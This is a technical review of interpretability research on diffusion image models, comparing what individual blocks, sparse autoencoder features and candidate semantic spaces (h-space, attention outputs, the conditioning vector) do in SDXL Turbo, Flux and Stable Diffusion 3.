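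SafeDIG has the largest evaluation in the table, but it measures only whether two classifiers flag a picture, not whether a feature has the meaning a person would give it. The evidence that single Flux features cause recognisable changes consists of pictures that the researchers selected. These pictures show that such features exist in Flux Schnell, but they don't establish whether the features are as common or as reliable as those in SDXL Turbo's down.2.1.

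Other dictionaries for diffusion transformers fill some gaps in these studies. TIDE accounts for the denoising timestep, and Xu and colleagues' D-Scope study includes a steering benchmark. For Flux, the most useful next experiment would be to apply the sensitivity and causality tests from the SDXL Turbo study to Shabalin and colleagues' labelled features. They have published their code, and both tests need only captions, generated images and a similarity score.

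The Flux results also come largely from one block, double-stream block 18, which all three teams used. Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary for each of four SDXL Turbo blocks, so they could compare the blocks. Shabalin and colleagues also trained dictionaries at other depths of Flux, but compared them by reconstruction quality, which doesn't show whether those layers represent different things.

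## What individual blocks do in SDXL Turbo, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

Surkov and colleagues used their four SDXL Turbo dictionaries to study what each block contributes to an image. They propose that down.2.1 sets the overall composition, up.0.0 adds local detail, and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style, while the role of mid.0 remains unclear. They call this a preliminary hypothesis. Other researchers have skipped single blocks in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, or given some blocks of a transformer a different prompt. These experiments help to show whether blocks in transformers have similarly distinct roles.

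### The roles proposed for SDXL Turbo

SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block, terms for which Surkov and colleagues cite a YouTube tutorial. When they removed one block at a time, the resulting images broadly fit these names. Removing down.2.1 changed the size, orientation and framing of objects. Removing up.0.1 mainly affected colours and textures, and removing up.0.0 affected local details but left the composition mostly intact.

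The label for up.0.1 has the best support. Surkov and colleagues switched on single features with an empty prompt and measured the CLIP similarity between the resulting pictures and the word "texture". They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 765, how much the pixels in a feature's active regions differed from the average colour of those regions.

| Block | Similarity to "texture" | Colour difference |
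|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random pictures | 0.13 | 90.7 |

The features of up.0.1 produce the most texture-like pictures, which score higher than photographs of real textures (0.18). They are also active on the regions with the most uniform colour. The differences between blocks are small compared with the variation between features, so many individual features won't fit these descriptions.

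Features of up.0.1 also act locally. When Surkov and colleagues turned features down strongly, pixels changed by 125.0 where the feature was active and 26.8 elsewhere for up.0.1, compared with 148.2 and 116.0 for down.2.1. These labels follow the paper's text, which describes a stronger effect inside the active regions. The table's caption reverses them, but the text is probably right, since the example pictures show that up.0.1 edits leave the surroundings almost unchanged. Some locality is built into the test, because it changes the activations only where the feature is active, so the spread of down.2.1's effect over the whole picture is more informative than the locality of up.0.1's.

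"Composition" describes down.2.1 only loosely, because its features seem to determine what is in a picture at least as much as how it is arranged. In the picture of the sloth professor at a barbecue, several of the block's features correspond to phrases in the prompt, such as "wearing a tuxedo" and "party". Other features have GPT-4o captions about eyewear, dresses, sneakers and indoor plants.

Surkov and colleagues are less consistent about mid.0. They hypothesize that it handles "low-level semantics", but elsewhere they suggest that it encodes more abstract information. Many of its features depend on position. For example, some are active on the left border of the main object or at the edge of the picture. Rescaling these position-dependent features has only subtle effects.

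### Why few benchmark edits use down.2.1

On RIEBench, the editing benchmark that moves features from one generation run to another, Surkov and colleagues counted how many of the features selected for each kind of edit came from each block. Most came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for edits involving objects, content or pose. These counts fit the proposed roles of both blocks.

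But few of the selected features came from down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues find this surprising, because adding this block's features by hand has strong effects. Removing the whole block also changes the image about as much as removing any other transformer block.

The paired prompts could explain much of the discrepancy. A bunny and a pig generated from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one word, are likely to be similar in size and position. The ranking score is the difference between a feature's share of the block's activity in the two runs. A feature that sets the same framing in both pictures therefore scores close to zero, even if removing it would ruin the picture.

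The ranking may also favour blocks in which a few features account for most of the change. Since the scores are differences between shares, they add up to zero within each block:

$$\sum_{\rho} \gamma_\rho = 0 .$$

Let $D$ be the sum of a block's positive scores, which is the share of activity that shifts from some features to others. If $m$ features gain equally, each scores $D/m$. Suppose 30% of the activity in one block shifts evenly to 100 features, while 15% of the activity in another shifts evenly to 10. Each feature that gains activity scores 0.003 in the first block and 0.015 in the second, so the ten features from the second block rank highest even though half as much of its activity shifted.

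The score doesn't measure the effect on the picture either. Dividing by a block's total activity removes any difference in strength between blocks. The counts show where individual features differ most between the runs, which may not be where an edit would work best. A direct test would move the same number of features from one block at a time and compare the edited pictures. Prompt pairs that specify different layouts would also help.

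Most features for pose edits come from up.0.0, even though changing a pose should involve composition. This counts somewhat against the name "composition", but the evidence is weak because there are only 20 pose examples, the fewest in any category.

The evidence about mid.0 also conflicts. Surkov and colleagues infer from the counts that the block has little causal impact, but removing it changes the picture more than removing any of the seven transformer blocks they left out. The block is clearly necessary, even if its individual features are hard to use for editing.

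### Why a U-Net might encourage fixed roles

In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) say that researchers understand well what U-Net layers do, but not yet what diffusion transformer layers do. A U-Net has small grids, which suit decisions about layout, and large grids, which suit fine detail. Flux has only one grid size, so its architecture doesn't force coarse decisions to come before fine ones.

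Resolution can't explain the roles that Surkov and colleagues found, however, because all four of their blocks work on a 16 by 16 grid. But the blocks differ in their place in the network. Those on the up path receive feature maps from the down path through skip connections, whereas mid.0 doesn't. These connections carry information around the bottleneck, so later blocks don't depend entirely on mid.0, which may be one reason its role is hard to identify.

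A block is also a much larger unit in SDXL Turbo than in Flux. Each of the four blocks contains ten transformer layers, so removing one takes out ten rounds of attention and MLP, while each of Flux's 57 blocks contains a single round. If Flux spread the function of up.0.1 over ten consecutive blocks, removing any one of them might have little effect. Removing ten Flux blocks at once would be a fairer comparison, but the choice of which ten to remove would be arbitrary because Flux has no natural groups of that size.

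If early blocks affect layout and late ones affect texture, depth alone may explain this coarse ordering, without a division of labour like the one proposed for SDXL Turbo. A change in Flux's first block passes through 56 more blocks, whose attention layers can spread it across the picture. After the last block, only the output layer remains, and it decodes each token separately. A change in the last block can therefore alter each patch, but there are no later blocks to reorganise the picture in that pass.

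### Skipping blocks in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

Avrahami and colleagues tested every block of Flux Dev with 64 prompts from ChatGPT, most of them about one main object. They generated a picture for each prompt in 15 steps, then repeated the process with one block skipped, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged. They define a block's vitality as

$$\text{vitality}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\, M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big),$$

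where $k$ is the number of pictures, $M_{\text{full}}$ is the full model, $M_{-\ell}$ is the model without block $\ell$, and $d$ is the similarity of their pictures for the same seed $s$ and prompt $p$. DINOv2 features provide the similarity measure, so a block has high vitality if skipping it changes the picture a lot.

The ten most vital blocks are numbers 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Blocks 0 to 18 are double-stream and the rest are single-stream, so each group has five vital blocks. The double-stream group is half the size, so a double-stream block is twice as likely to be vital.

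Avrahami and colleagues conclude that the vital blocks are spread across the transformer and that a block's position has no simple relationship to its importance. But their supplementary results suggest more of a pattern. When they repeated the ranking with three other similarity measures, blocks 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 53, 54 and 56 were in the top ten every time. These blocks are at the start of the network, at the end of the double-stream part and near the end of the network. Blocks 25 and 28, the only vital ones between 18 and 53, drop out of the top ten when similarity is measured with CLIP or LPIPS.

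Skipping different vital blocks in Flux Dev also has different effects. Skipping block 0 produces pure noise, skipping block 18 changes the image's global structure and its subject's identity, and skipping block 56 changes textures and fine details. Skipping blocks 5 and 52, neither of which is vital, makes little difference.

This resembles what happened when Surkov and colleagues removed down.2.1 and up.0.1 from SDXL Turbo. In both experiments, researchers removed blocks and described the changes by eye. The result for block 56, the last block, is stronger than it would be in one-step generation, because Flux Dev's prediction at each of the 15 steps affects the input to the next. Errors from removing the block could have built up and disturbed the layout, but mainly the details changed.

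The result for block 0 shows why deleting a block may not reveal its role. Later blocks were trained to use block 0's output, so they may fail without it even if block 0 only puts the input into a suitable form. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of block 18.

In Stable Diffusion 3 medium, Avrahami and colleagues found only four vital blocks: 0, 7, 8 and 9. Skipping block 0 again produced noise, and skipping any one of the other three severely distorted the picture. Skipping block 1 or block 21 had only modest effects. The model has 24 blocks, all double-stream, and none of the vital ones is near the end. It therefore has no clear counterpart to Flux's block 56, even though both models are multimodal diffusion transformers.

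The vital blocks are also useful for editing. Avrahami and colleagues generated the original picture and the edited one in parallel, and in the vital blocks they replaced the edited picture's image keys and values with the original's. The result matched the new prompt and preserved the rest of the scene. When they made the replacement in all the blocks, Flux tended to copy the original despite the new prompt. Replacing them only in the non-vital blocks made the edited picture lose much of its resemblance to the original.

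Avrahami and colleagues used one set of blocks in Flux to add an object, change a pose and change the whole scene. In RIEBench, by contrast, the main source of features depends on the kind of edit. The methods differ, since Avrahami and colleagues use the blocks to preserve the original image and leave the edit to the prompt. Still, their success doesn't depend on Flux having separate blocks for composition, detail and style. Leaving out a fifth of the vital blocks made a negligible difference, so the exact set isn't critical either.

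### The jump in text norms at the end of the double-stream blocks

Shabalin and colleagues compared the norm of Flux's residual stream (the length of its activation vectors) across blocks. The norm of the text tokens jumps at block 18, the last double-stream block, and they suggest that the jump may mark a distinct stage of processing. Norms also generally increase over the denoising steps, by about a factor of ten.

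The jump comes just before text and image tokens start to share one set of weights. Block 18 could be converting the text into a form that suits the shared weights, or it could be adding a few very large values that carry little information about the prompt. A norm can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the length of a vector.

A larger norm does have one predictable effect. LayerNorm largely removes a token's overall scale, so what the next block receives depends mostly on the token's direction. If a token has norm $N$ and a block adds an update of norm $u < N$, the direction can turn by at most

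$$\theta_{\max} = \arcsin(u/N).$$

An update of norm 1 can turn a vector of norm $N$ by at most 30° when $N = 2$, but only about 3° when $N = 20$. So unless the updates grow as well, the text tokens should change direction less in the single-stream blocks than in the double-stream ones. Researchers could check this by measuring how much each block turns the text vectors.

The jump, the effect of skipping block 18 and the exploratory experiments by Surkov and colleagues all suggest that something important happens at this block, but they don't show that it has the same role as down.2.1. The SAE studies of Flux examined the block's image tokens, whereas the jump is in the text tokens, so the features they found can't explain it. A useful test would be to look for a similar jump in Stable Diffusion 3, which never switches to shared weights. Finding one would be evidence against the switch being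 the cause.

### Changing the prompt in some of the blocks

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, look for the blocks through which a particular piece of knowledge, such as what Batman looks like, enters the picture. They start by measuring how much each word contributes to the image tokens through attention. In one block, the contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

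$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the text token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. A word can receive a lot of attention but contribute little if its value vector is small, which is why the formula includes more than the attention weight. They average this over image tokens, prompts and seeds, then rank the blocks.

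To test the ranking, the researchers generate an image from the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert" but give the top $K$ blocks the text "a character walking through a desert". If Batman disappears, those blocks were necessary for drawing him from the prompt. The test set covers 1,108 artistic styles and smaller numbers of copyrighted characters, celebrities, landmarks, animals and unsafe subjects. They applied the method to PixArt-α, SANA and Flux.

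In SANA, the knowledge is concentrated in a few blocks, while in PixArt-α it is more spread out. How concentrated it is also varies by subject. In Flux, changing the text in two of the 57 blocks noticeably reduces the similarity to copyrighted characters, but animals depend on more of the network. Among the artists tested on PixArt-α, four of the 28 blocks were enough to localise about 80% of the styles. Picasso's style typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. An informal check with GPT-4o suggested that simpler, more abstract styles tend to need fewer blocks.

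The Flux and PixArt-α results aren't directly comparable. PixArt-α's prompt vectors are fixed, so changing them in one block doesn't affect the text that other blocks receive. In Flux, changes to the text tokens carry forward to later blocks. Zarei and colleagues describe overwriting the input to the chosen blocks but don't mention restoring the original text afterwards. If they overwrote the text at block 5 without restoring it, blocks 6 to 56 would also receive text derived from the neutral prompt. The large effect of two blocks in Flux may then come partly from all the blocks after them.

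The blocks with the highest attention contribution also don't always have the largest effect on the picture. For PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared six blocks chosen by their ranking with every run of six consecutive blocks, wrapping from the last block to the first. Changing the prompt in the chosen blocks reduced a style-similarity score by 0.070, whereas the best consecutive run reduced it by 0.081. The ranking is a good approximation and takes much less computation than trying every run, but it misses some of the blocks that matter most. The average over all 28 runs would show how much of the effect depends on which blocks are chosen, rather than on changing the prompt in any six.

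A third method reads information from the network without changing it. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, add extra text tokens for concepts such as "cat" or "sky" to Flux. These tokens pass through the weights of the text stream and draw on the image tokens, but the image tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same. The researchers then compare the attention outputs of the image and concept tokens,

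$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}\big(o_x\, o_c^\top\big),$$

to make a map of where each concept appears. They report that their maps outperform 11 other methods on an image segmentation benchmark, including one that uses SDXL's cross-attention. This is good evidence that Flux's double-stream blocks contain information about where objects are. It doesn't give any single block a role, because the method averages the maps over these blocks, and it doesn't test whether Flux uses the information.

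### Named roles, a coarse ordering and differences in importance

These experiments support different kinds of claims, so testing whether a U-Net result transfers to a transformer requires using the same method on both.

| Experiment | What it measures | U-Nets | Diffusion transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block | How much the network depends on it | Composition for down.2.1, colour and texture for up.0.1 | Structure for block 18 and texture for block 56 in Flux; severe distortion for blocks 7–9 in Stable Diffusion 3 |
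| Counting selected features | Where activity differs between two pictures | Mostly up.0.0 for objects, up.0.1 for style | No equivalent in the Flux dictionary studies |
| Changing the prompt by layer | Where the prompt affects the picture | Different layers for styles and objects | Few blocks for some subjects, many for others |

According to Surkov and colleagues, Voynov and colleagues gave each U-Net layer its own prompt embedding and found that some layers had more influence on style and others on objects. Zarei and colleagues report how concentrated each kind of knowledge is and how this differs between models, but they don't identify a style block or an object block that recurs across transformers.

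The roles named for SDXL Turbo's blocks therefore haven't carried over to Flux or Stable Diffusion 3. Even within SDXL Turbo, only up.0.0 and up.0.1 have roles supported by both removal and feature counts. Flux has no known counterpart to up.0.1, and its vital blocks are in different places from those of Stable Diffusion 3. In every model tested, though, some blocks matter much more than others.

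Some evidence suggests that, broadly, earlier blocks handle layout and later ones texture. *StitchEdit* (2026) calls this a consistent finding in diffusion transformers, citing earlier studies, and uses it to motivate a layer-by-layer training method for Qwen-Image-Edit. The effects of skipping blocks 18 and 56 in Flux Dev fit this pattern, but those are only two blocks. The results for Stable Diffusion 3 neither confirm nor rule it out, because we can't tell from a severely distorted picture whether the missing block contributed layout or texture.

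The number of denoising steps may affect the ordering as much as the architecture does. Surkov and colleagues suggest that SDXL Turbo's blocks go from composition to style within one pass, much as many-step models do over the course of denoising. Avrahami and colleagues ran Flux Dev for 15 steps, so the whole process didn't have to fit into one pass. Repeating their experiment on Flux Schnell, with one step and then with four, would show whether the same blocks remain vital when only the number of steps changes.

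## The U-Net bottleneck as a semantic space and the search for a transformer equivalent

The bottleneck block of SDXL Turbo, mid.0, has no clear role. In smaller U-Nets, however, researchers could edit a picture by changing only the bottleneck activations. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, named the space of these activations h-space and presented it as the first semantic space discovered inside a frozen diffusion model.

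A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, so this result can't carry over in its original form. Another place in the transformer might serve the same purpose. Changing the activations there would have to change the output, and directions in that space would have to match things a person could name. A larger push along a direction should produce more of the same change, and one direction should work on many images. An editor should also be able to change one part of the picture without changing the rest.

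### How an edit at the bottleneck works

At each denoising step, the deepest feature map $h_t$ is a small grid of vectors, and an edit adds an offset $\Delta h_t$ to it. To find the offset for a smile, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to compare the change from the original picture to the edited one, $\Delta I$, with the change from the phrase "face" to "smiling face", $\Delta T$. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I\rVert\,\lVert \Delta T\rVert},$$

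along with a penalty for changing the picture more than necessary. In most of their experiments, a small network computes the offset from $h_t$ and the timestep, so each image gets its own. Training this network took about 20 minutes and 1,000 images per attribute. The offsets apply only during the early steps, when the model settles the main content. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still describes this approach as its starting point for editing.

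Kwon and colleagues also changed the sampler. With $\hat\epsilon$ for the network's noise estimate, an ordinary deterministic step is

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}, \qquad D_t = \sigma_{t-1}\hat\epsilon .$$

$P_t$ is the predicted clean picture, and the direction term $D_t$ puts back the noise that should remain at the next step. If an edit changes $\hat\epsilon$ by $\delta$ in both terms, the result changes by

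$$\left(\sigma_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha_{t-1}\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\right)\delta .$$

The two parts nearly cancel when the steps are small. For a step with $\alpha_{t-1}^2 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_t^2 = 0.4995$, the bracket is about $-0.0007$. Kwon and colleagues therefore apply the edit to the predicted picture and keep the original direction term:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}P_t\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t)\big).$$

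In the example, the same $\delta$ now changes the result by about $-0.71\,\delta$, a thousand times as much. This is called the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It takes two passes per step, one with the edit and one without.

The cancellation is a fairly weak obstacle to editing, because ordinary denoising also consists of many tiny changes. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated the cancellation with random perturbations, whereas an edit pushes in the same direction at every step, so its effects can add up. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied their edits to both terms and still changed pictures as intended. They found that the asymmetric version mainly makes the edits stronger.

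This rule doesn't require a U-Net. For a model like Flux, which predicts velocity, suppose an edit changes the prediction by $\delta$ and the sampler moves from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$. The ordinary step changes the result by $(s-t)\delta$, and the asymmetric step changes it by $-(1-s)t\,\delta$. For a step from 0.50 to 0.46, these changes are $-0.04\,\delta$ and $-0.27\,\delta$. In one-step generation, with $t=1$ and $s=0$, both equal $-\delta$, because the sampler adds no noise back and there is no direction term to preserve. The update rule therefore transfers easily, but it isn't obvious which activations in a transformer should receive the offset.

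### The evidence for linear, reusable directions

Kwon and colleagues tested whether one offset works on different images by optimising an offset that made a single face smile, then adding it while generating other faces. Those faces smiled too. An offset to the noise estimate, tested the same way, distorted the other faces. Averaging the offsets of 20 images gave almost the same edits as using each image's own offset, and so did averaging over both images and timesteps.

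Scaling an offset changed the strength of the attribute gradually. Negative scales also worked, though they hadn't appeared in training, and adding several offsets combined their attributes. Random offsets as large as the one for smiling changed the pictures only slightly and left them realistic, so the size of the offset alone doesn't explain the smile.

Most of this evidence consists of example pictures. Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. Participants preferred the h-space edits 95% of the time for attributes within a face model's training domain, but 63% of the time for attributes outside it, such as a Pixar style. Because the comparison measured preference, it doesn't show that a fixed direction produced the edits.

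The models were small and mostly unconditional, so they took no prompt, and each had learned one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. This probably makes reusable directions easier to find. In the face dataset CelebA-HQ, eyes and mouths are in roughly the same place in every photograph, so an offset at fixed grid positions reaches the mouth each time. The same offset would miss the mouth of someone at the edge of a street scene. Kwon and colleagues left latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion to later work, noting that those models' bottlenecks might carry a different meaning. They also found that their edits rarely affected the overall style or peripheral objects.

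Later studies support reuse, with qualifications. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a large overlap between directions found separately for individual images, and averages them into shared ones. However, an averaged direction can point away from the changes locally available for a given image. *SCALEX* (2025) describes raw h-space activations as noisy and strongly dependent on the timestep, though trained directions can stay consistent. A direction can be reusable while the activations vary, because adding the same change, such as a smile, to two different activations doesn't make them alike.

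*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that in a latent diffusion model, pictures by different artists form separate clusters in h-space at timesteps 0, 10, 25 and 50. If these are out of the usual 1,000 timesteps, they cover only the lightest noise. The clusters are evidence that style can be read from h-space, which the study also uses to guide generation.

### Directions without text, and what the bottleneck leaves out

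Kwon and colleagues' method uses CLIP to define what counts as a smile, so its directions could partly reflect CLIP. Haas and colleagues found directions without CLIP by generating random faces with a model trained on CelebA, recording $h_t$ at every timestep, and applying principal component analysis. Moving along several of the components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Steps of the same length in random directions changed the faces only slightly, and larger steps soon degraded the picture.

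Their other unsupervised method looks for the offsets that change a particular picture most. It takes the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the bottleneck,

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \hat\epsilon(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t},$$

and computes its leading right singular vectors, optionally for a chosen region of the picture. The full matrix is too large to compute, so the algorithm multiplies trial vectors by $J_t^\top J_t$ repeatedly until they settle on the dominant directions. These opened or closed eyes and mouths and raised eyebrows. A direction found on one face at one timestep also worked at the other timesteps and on other faces. Spatial edits are therefore possible in h-space, at least for aligned faces.

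Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every step but kept each picture's own noise. High-level content such as gender moved to the other picture, while the backgrounds stayed. They conclude that h-space determines most of the high-level content but "does not completely specify the generated image". The skip connections carry the rest around the bottleneck. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, also had to adjust the skip connections when they moved one image's content into another through h-space.

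### Sparse features trained towards a concept

Directions in h-space can also mix attributes. *CASL* shows that scaling Asyrp's smile direction changes a person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender as well. It proposes that such a direction is a sum of a few cleaner ones. It tries to separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on bottleneck activations from small U-Nets like those Kwon and colleagues used.

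After training the SAE, the method freezes its encoder and fits a linear map $W_\Delta$ from the sparse coefficients $z$ to an offset for one concept, with a CLIP-based editing loss. It then keeps only the $k$ coefficients with the largest weights in this map. With $a$ equal to the chosen strength for those coefficients and zero for the others, the edit is

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta(a \odot z).$$

To test for a causal effect, *CASL* adds this offset and measures the Editing Precision Ratio. This ratio is the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in unrelated ones, with both changes scored by classifiers. The table gives averages and spreads for four facial attributes.

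| Attribute | CASL | Asyrp | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 ± 2.32 | 3.20 ± 2.18 | 3.36 ± 2.06 |
| Big nose | 1.06 ± 0.61 | 0.94 ± 0.61 | 1.04 ± 0.78 |
| Young | 1.82 ± 1.12 | 1.69 ± 1.22 | 1.54 ± 0.99 |
| Beard | 2.16 ± 1.08 | 1.74 ± 1.27 | 2.06 ± 1.54 |

CASL has the better averages, but the spreads overlap heavily. A ratio of 1 means the target changed no more than the average unrelated attribute, so the nose edit is barely specific. For smiling, a face-recognition network also scored CASL's edited face as more similar to the original (0.57, compared with 0.24 for Asyrp), which fits the claim that Asyrp's direction also changes identity.

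The test shows that changing a few coefficients is enough to produce an edit. It is weaker evidence that these coefficients represent the concept, because training had already fitted $W_\Delta$ to make the concept appear. The directions that change the image are also columns of $W_\Delta$, not of the SAE's decoder. Fitting the same kind of map to a random sparse dictionary would show how much the learned features contribute.

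### What made the bottleneck a natural choice

The bottleneck has the lowest resolution in the U-Net, so each position represents a large area of the image. Its activations have passed through the whole downsampling path, and the skip connections have not yet mixed fine detail back in. Researchers could therefore choose it as a candidate semantic space from the architecture alone.

The bottleneck is named for its small number of positions, and it can still hold a large amount of data. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDXL's bottleneck, or h-space, has 1,280 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, which is about 1.3 million numbers. That is 20 times as many as the 65,536 in the latent that enters the network. Skip connections also bypass the bottleneck, so it is unclear which part of a diffusion model should count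 as its latent space, according to *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025).

In Flux, the number and width of the image tokens stay the same throughout, so no block's shape marks it as a bottleneck. A transformer may still concentrate meaning in some layer, but researchers can only find it by experiment. Calling a transformer's hidden states the counterpart of h-space doesn't identify which layer to test.

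### Self-attention and the averaging of noise

Lim and colleagues' method, DUNE, detects sudden jumps in h-space, the U-Net's bottleneck activations, during the first 40% of denoising and damps them to prevent visual artefacts. To extend it to transformers, they looked for activations that are similarly deep and free of noise, and they propose the self-attention states in the middle and deep layers.

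Their argument treats each token as a signal plus independent noise, $x_j = s_j + \varepsilon_j$. If attention gives token $j$ the weight $w_j$, it multiplies the noise's standard deviation by

$$\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

which lies between $1/\sqrt{N}$ and 1 for $N$ tokens. With 1,024 tokens, perfectly even attention would reduce the noise to a thirty-second of its original size, while attention to a single token wouldn't reduce it at all. Convolutions have a similar effect on the way down a U-Net. In SDXL's downsampling layers, Lim and colleagues measured factors of about 0.20 and 0.15.

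The formula is correct, but it doesn't establish an equivalent of h-space. Averaging also blurs the signal, and perfectly even attention would give every position the same output, so it would erase the location of a hat along with the noise. A transformer also adds the attention output back to the token it came from. For token $i$, the variance of the noise in this simplified model then becomes

$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + 2w_i + \sum_j w_j^2\Big),$$

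where $\sigma^2$ is the original variance. This is larger than before, so averaging alone can't make the residual stream progressively cleaner. Nor does the argument favour deep layers, since it applies to any attention layer, including those inside a U-Net.

Lim and colleagues report better pictures on several models and experiments that support their choice of layers. Those experiments concern artefacts. They show that intervening on deep attention states can improve a picture, but not that a direction in those states represents age or a smile. The intervention also had to change for transformers, where simply scaling the detected values was less stable, so DUNE blends them with a moving average from earlier steps.

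### The conditioning vector as a bottleneck

The single conditioning vector that controls AdaLN is a narrower passage, and Pham and colleagues call it a semantic bottleneck. In the class-conditional models they study, it is the 1,152-dimensional sum of a class embedding and a timestep embedding. Only about 10 to 20 of its dimensions have a magnitude above 0.1. In most of the six models, the vectors for different ImageNet classes have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

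To see which dimensions matter, the researchers set some of them to zero at every denoising step in REPA, one of the six models. The table gives FID, where lower is better, and the Inception Score, which is higher when the pictures are varied and a classifier recognises them with confidence.

| Dimensions set to zero | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 176 |
| 448 smallest | 7.2 | 172 |
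| 762 smallest | 9.2 | 125 |
| 1,110 smallest | 56.2 | 20 |
| 2 largest | 7.8 | 164 |
| 8 largest | 523.8 | 2 |

Pham and colleagues say that removing up to two thirds of the vector leaves quality largely unaffected. That holds for the 448 smallest dimensions, but removing 762 lowers the Inception Score by 29%. The effect of removing 1,110 shows that the small dimensions matter collectively, even though about 15 to 20 large ones account for most of the variance between classes.

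Removing the eight largest dimensions destroys the pictures, but this doesn't show that those dimensions hold the meaning. The vectors of different classes are so similar that much of their length must come from a component common to all classes, and deleting that component disrupts the scales and shifts in every layer, whatever the model is drawing. A plot of the class vectors gives better evidence of meaning, because the classes still form separate clusters when only the large dimensions remain. Pham and colleagues don't test whether moving along one dimension changes a single named attribute.

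The vector also has no spatial layout, so it can't directly put a hat on one person and not on another. U-Nets have conditioning vectors too, and Pham and colleagues find similar redundancy in U-Nets that include timestep embeddings, so the vector isn't really what replaced the bottleneck. The largest channels of the residual stream are another possible small control space, though in most models transplanting other channels worked about as well.

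### Attention outputs in Flux

The proposal closest in purpose to h-space comes from Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*. They edit the outputs of the attention layers in Flux Dev's double-stream blocks. To add eyeglasses to a portrait, the method computes each layer's output for the original prompt, for the word "eyeglasses" and for an empty prompt. With $u_e$ and $u_\varnothing$ for the last two, it removes from $u_e$ the part that points along $u_\varnothing$:

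$$u'_e = u_e - \frac{u_e\cdot u_\varnothing}{\lVert u_\varnothing\rVert^2}\,u_\varnothing .$$

It then adds $\lambda u'_e$ to the output for the original prompt. The subtraction is meant to leave only what the word contributes, since the output for the empty prompt reflects the image alone. An attention map for the word limits the edit to the relevant positions, so the user doesn't have to draw a mask.

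In the example pictures, raising $\lambda$ gradually strengthens a smile or changes a person's apparent gender. Dalva and colleagues assume linearity when they construct the direction, and these pictures are their main support for it. They also compared FluxSpace with four other methods on 60 images. Its eyeglass edits stayed closer to the original picture than those of LEDITS++, an editing method for SDXL (DINO similarity of 0.94 compared with 0.92), but matched the text less well (0.32 compared with 0.37). Weaker edits would produce the same pattern, but a study with 50 participants makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Participants rated how well each edit showed the requested change while preserving the person's features, and gave FluxSpace 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the next best method.

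The method also edits the CLIP part of the conditioning vector. With the attention edit switched off, moving this vector towards "comics style" gradually turned a portrait into a comic. So the conditioning vector causally affects style in Flux, although the edit applied only to the modulation of the text tokens.

FluxSpace doesn't show that one direction works on many images, because it recomputes $u'_e$ for every image, layer and step. The method could work just as well if Flux represented eyeglasses with a completely different vector in each portrait. Kwon and colleagues' averaging test would settle this. A researcher could average $u'_e$ over the edited positions of 20 portraits, separately for each layer and timestep, and add the result to a new portrait without running the "eyeglasses" prompt.

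### The five properties side by side

Unlike the directions in FluxSpace, each sparse feature from Flux's block 18 is a fixed vector that researchers have added to different pictures.

| Site | Semantic | Linear | Same across images | Spatially usable | Causally effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-space, small U-Nets | Yes | Yes, in examples | Yes, within one kind of picture | Yes, for aligned faces | Yes |
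| Deep self-attention states | Argued from theory | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for artefacts | Yes, for artefacts |
| AdaLN conditioning vector | Yes, for classes | Gradual style change in Flux | Not tested | No | Yes, mainly on the whole picture |
| Attention outputs in Flux | Yes | Yes, in examples | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse features, Flux block 18 | Yes, by label scores | Not tested systematically | Sometimes, if the prompt suits | Yes | Yes, in selected examples |

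The attention outputs in Flux combine four of the properties but lack the one that let the same h-space direction edit different pictures. The sparse features provide some of this property, since the same direction can be added to any picture, but its effect often depends on the prompt. None of these transformer sites has yet been shown to have all five properties.

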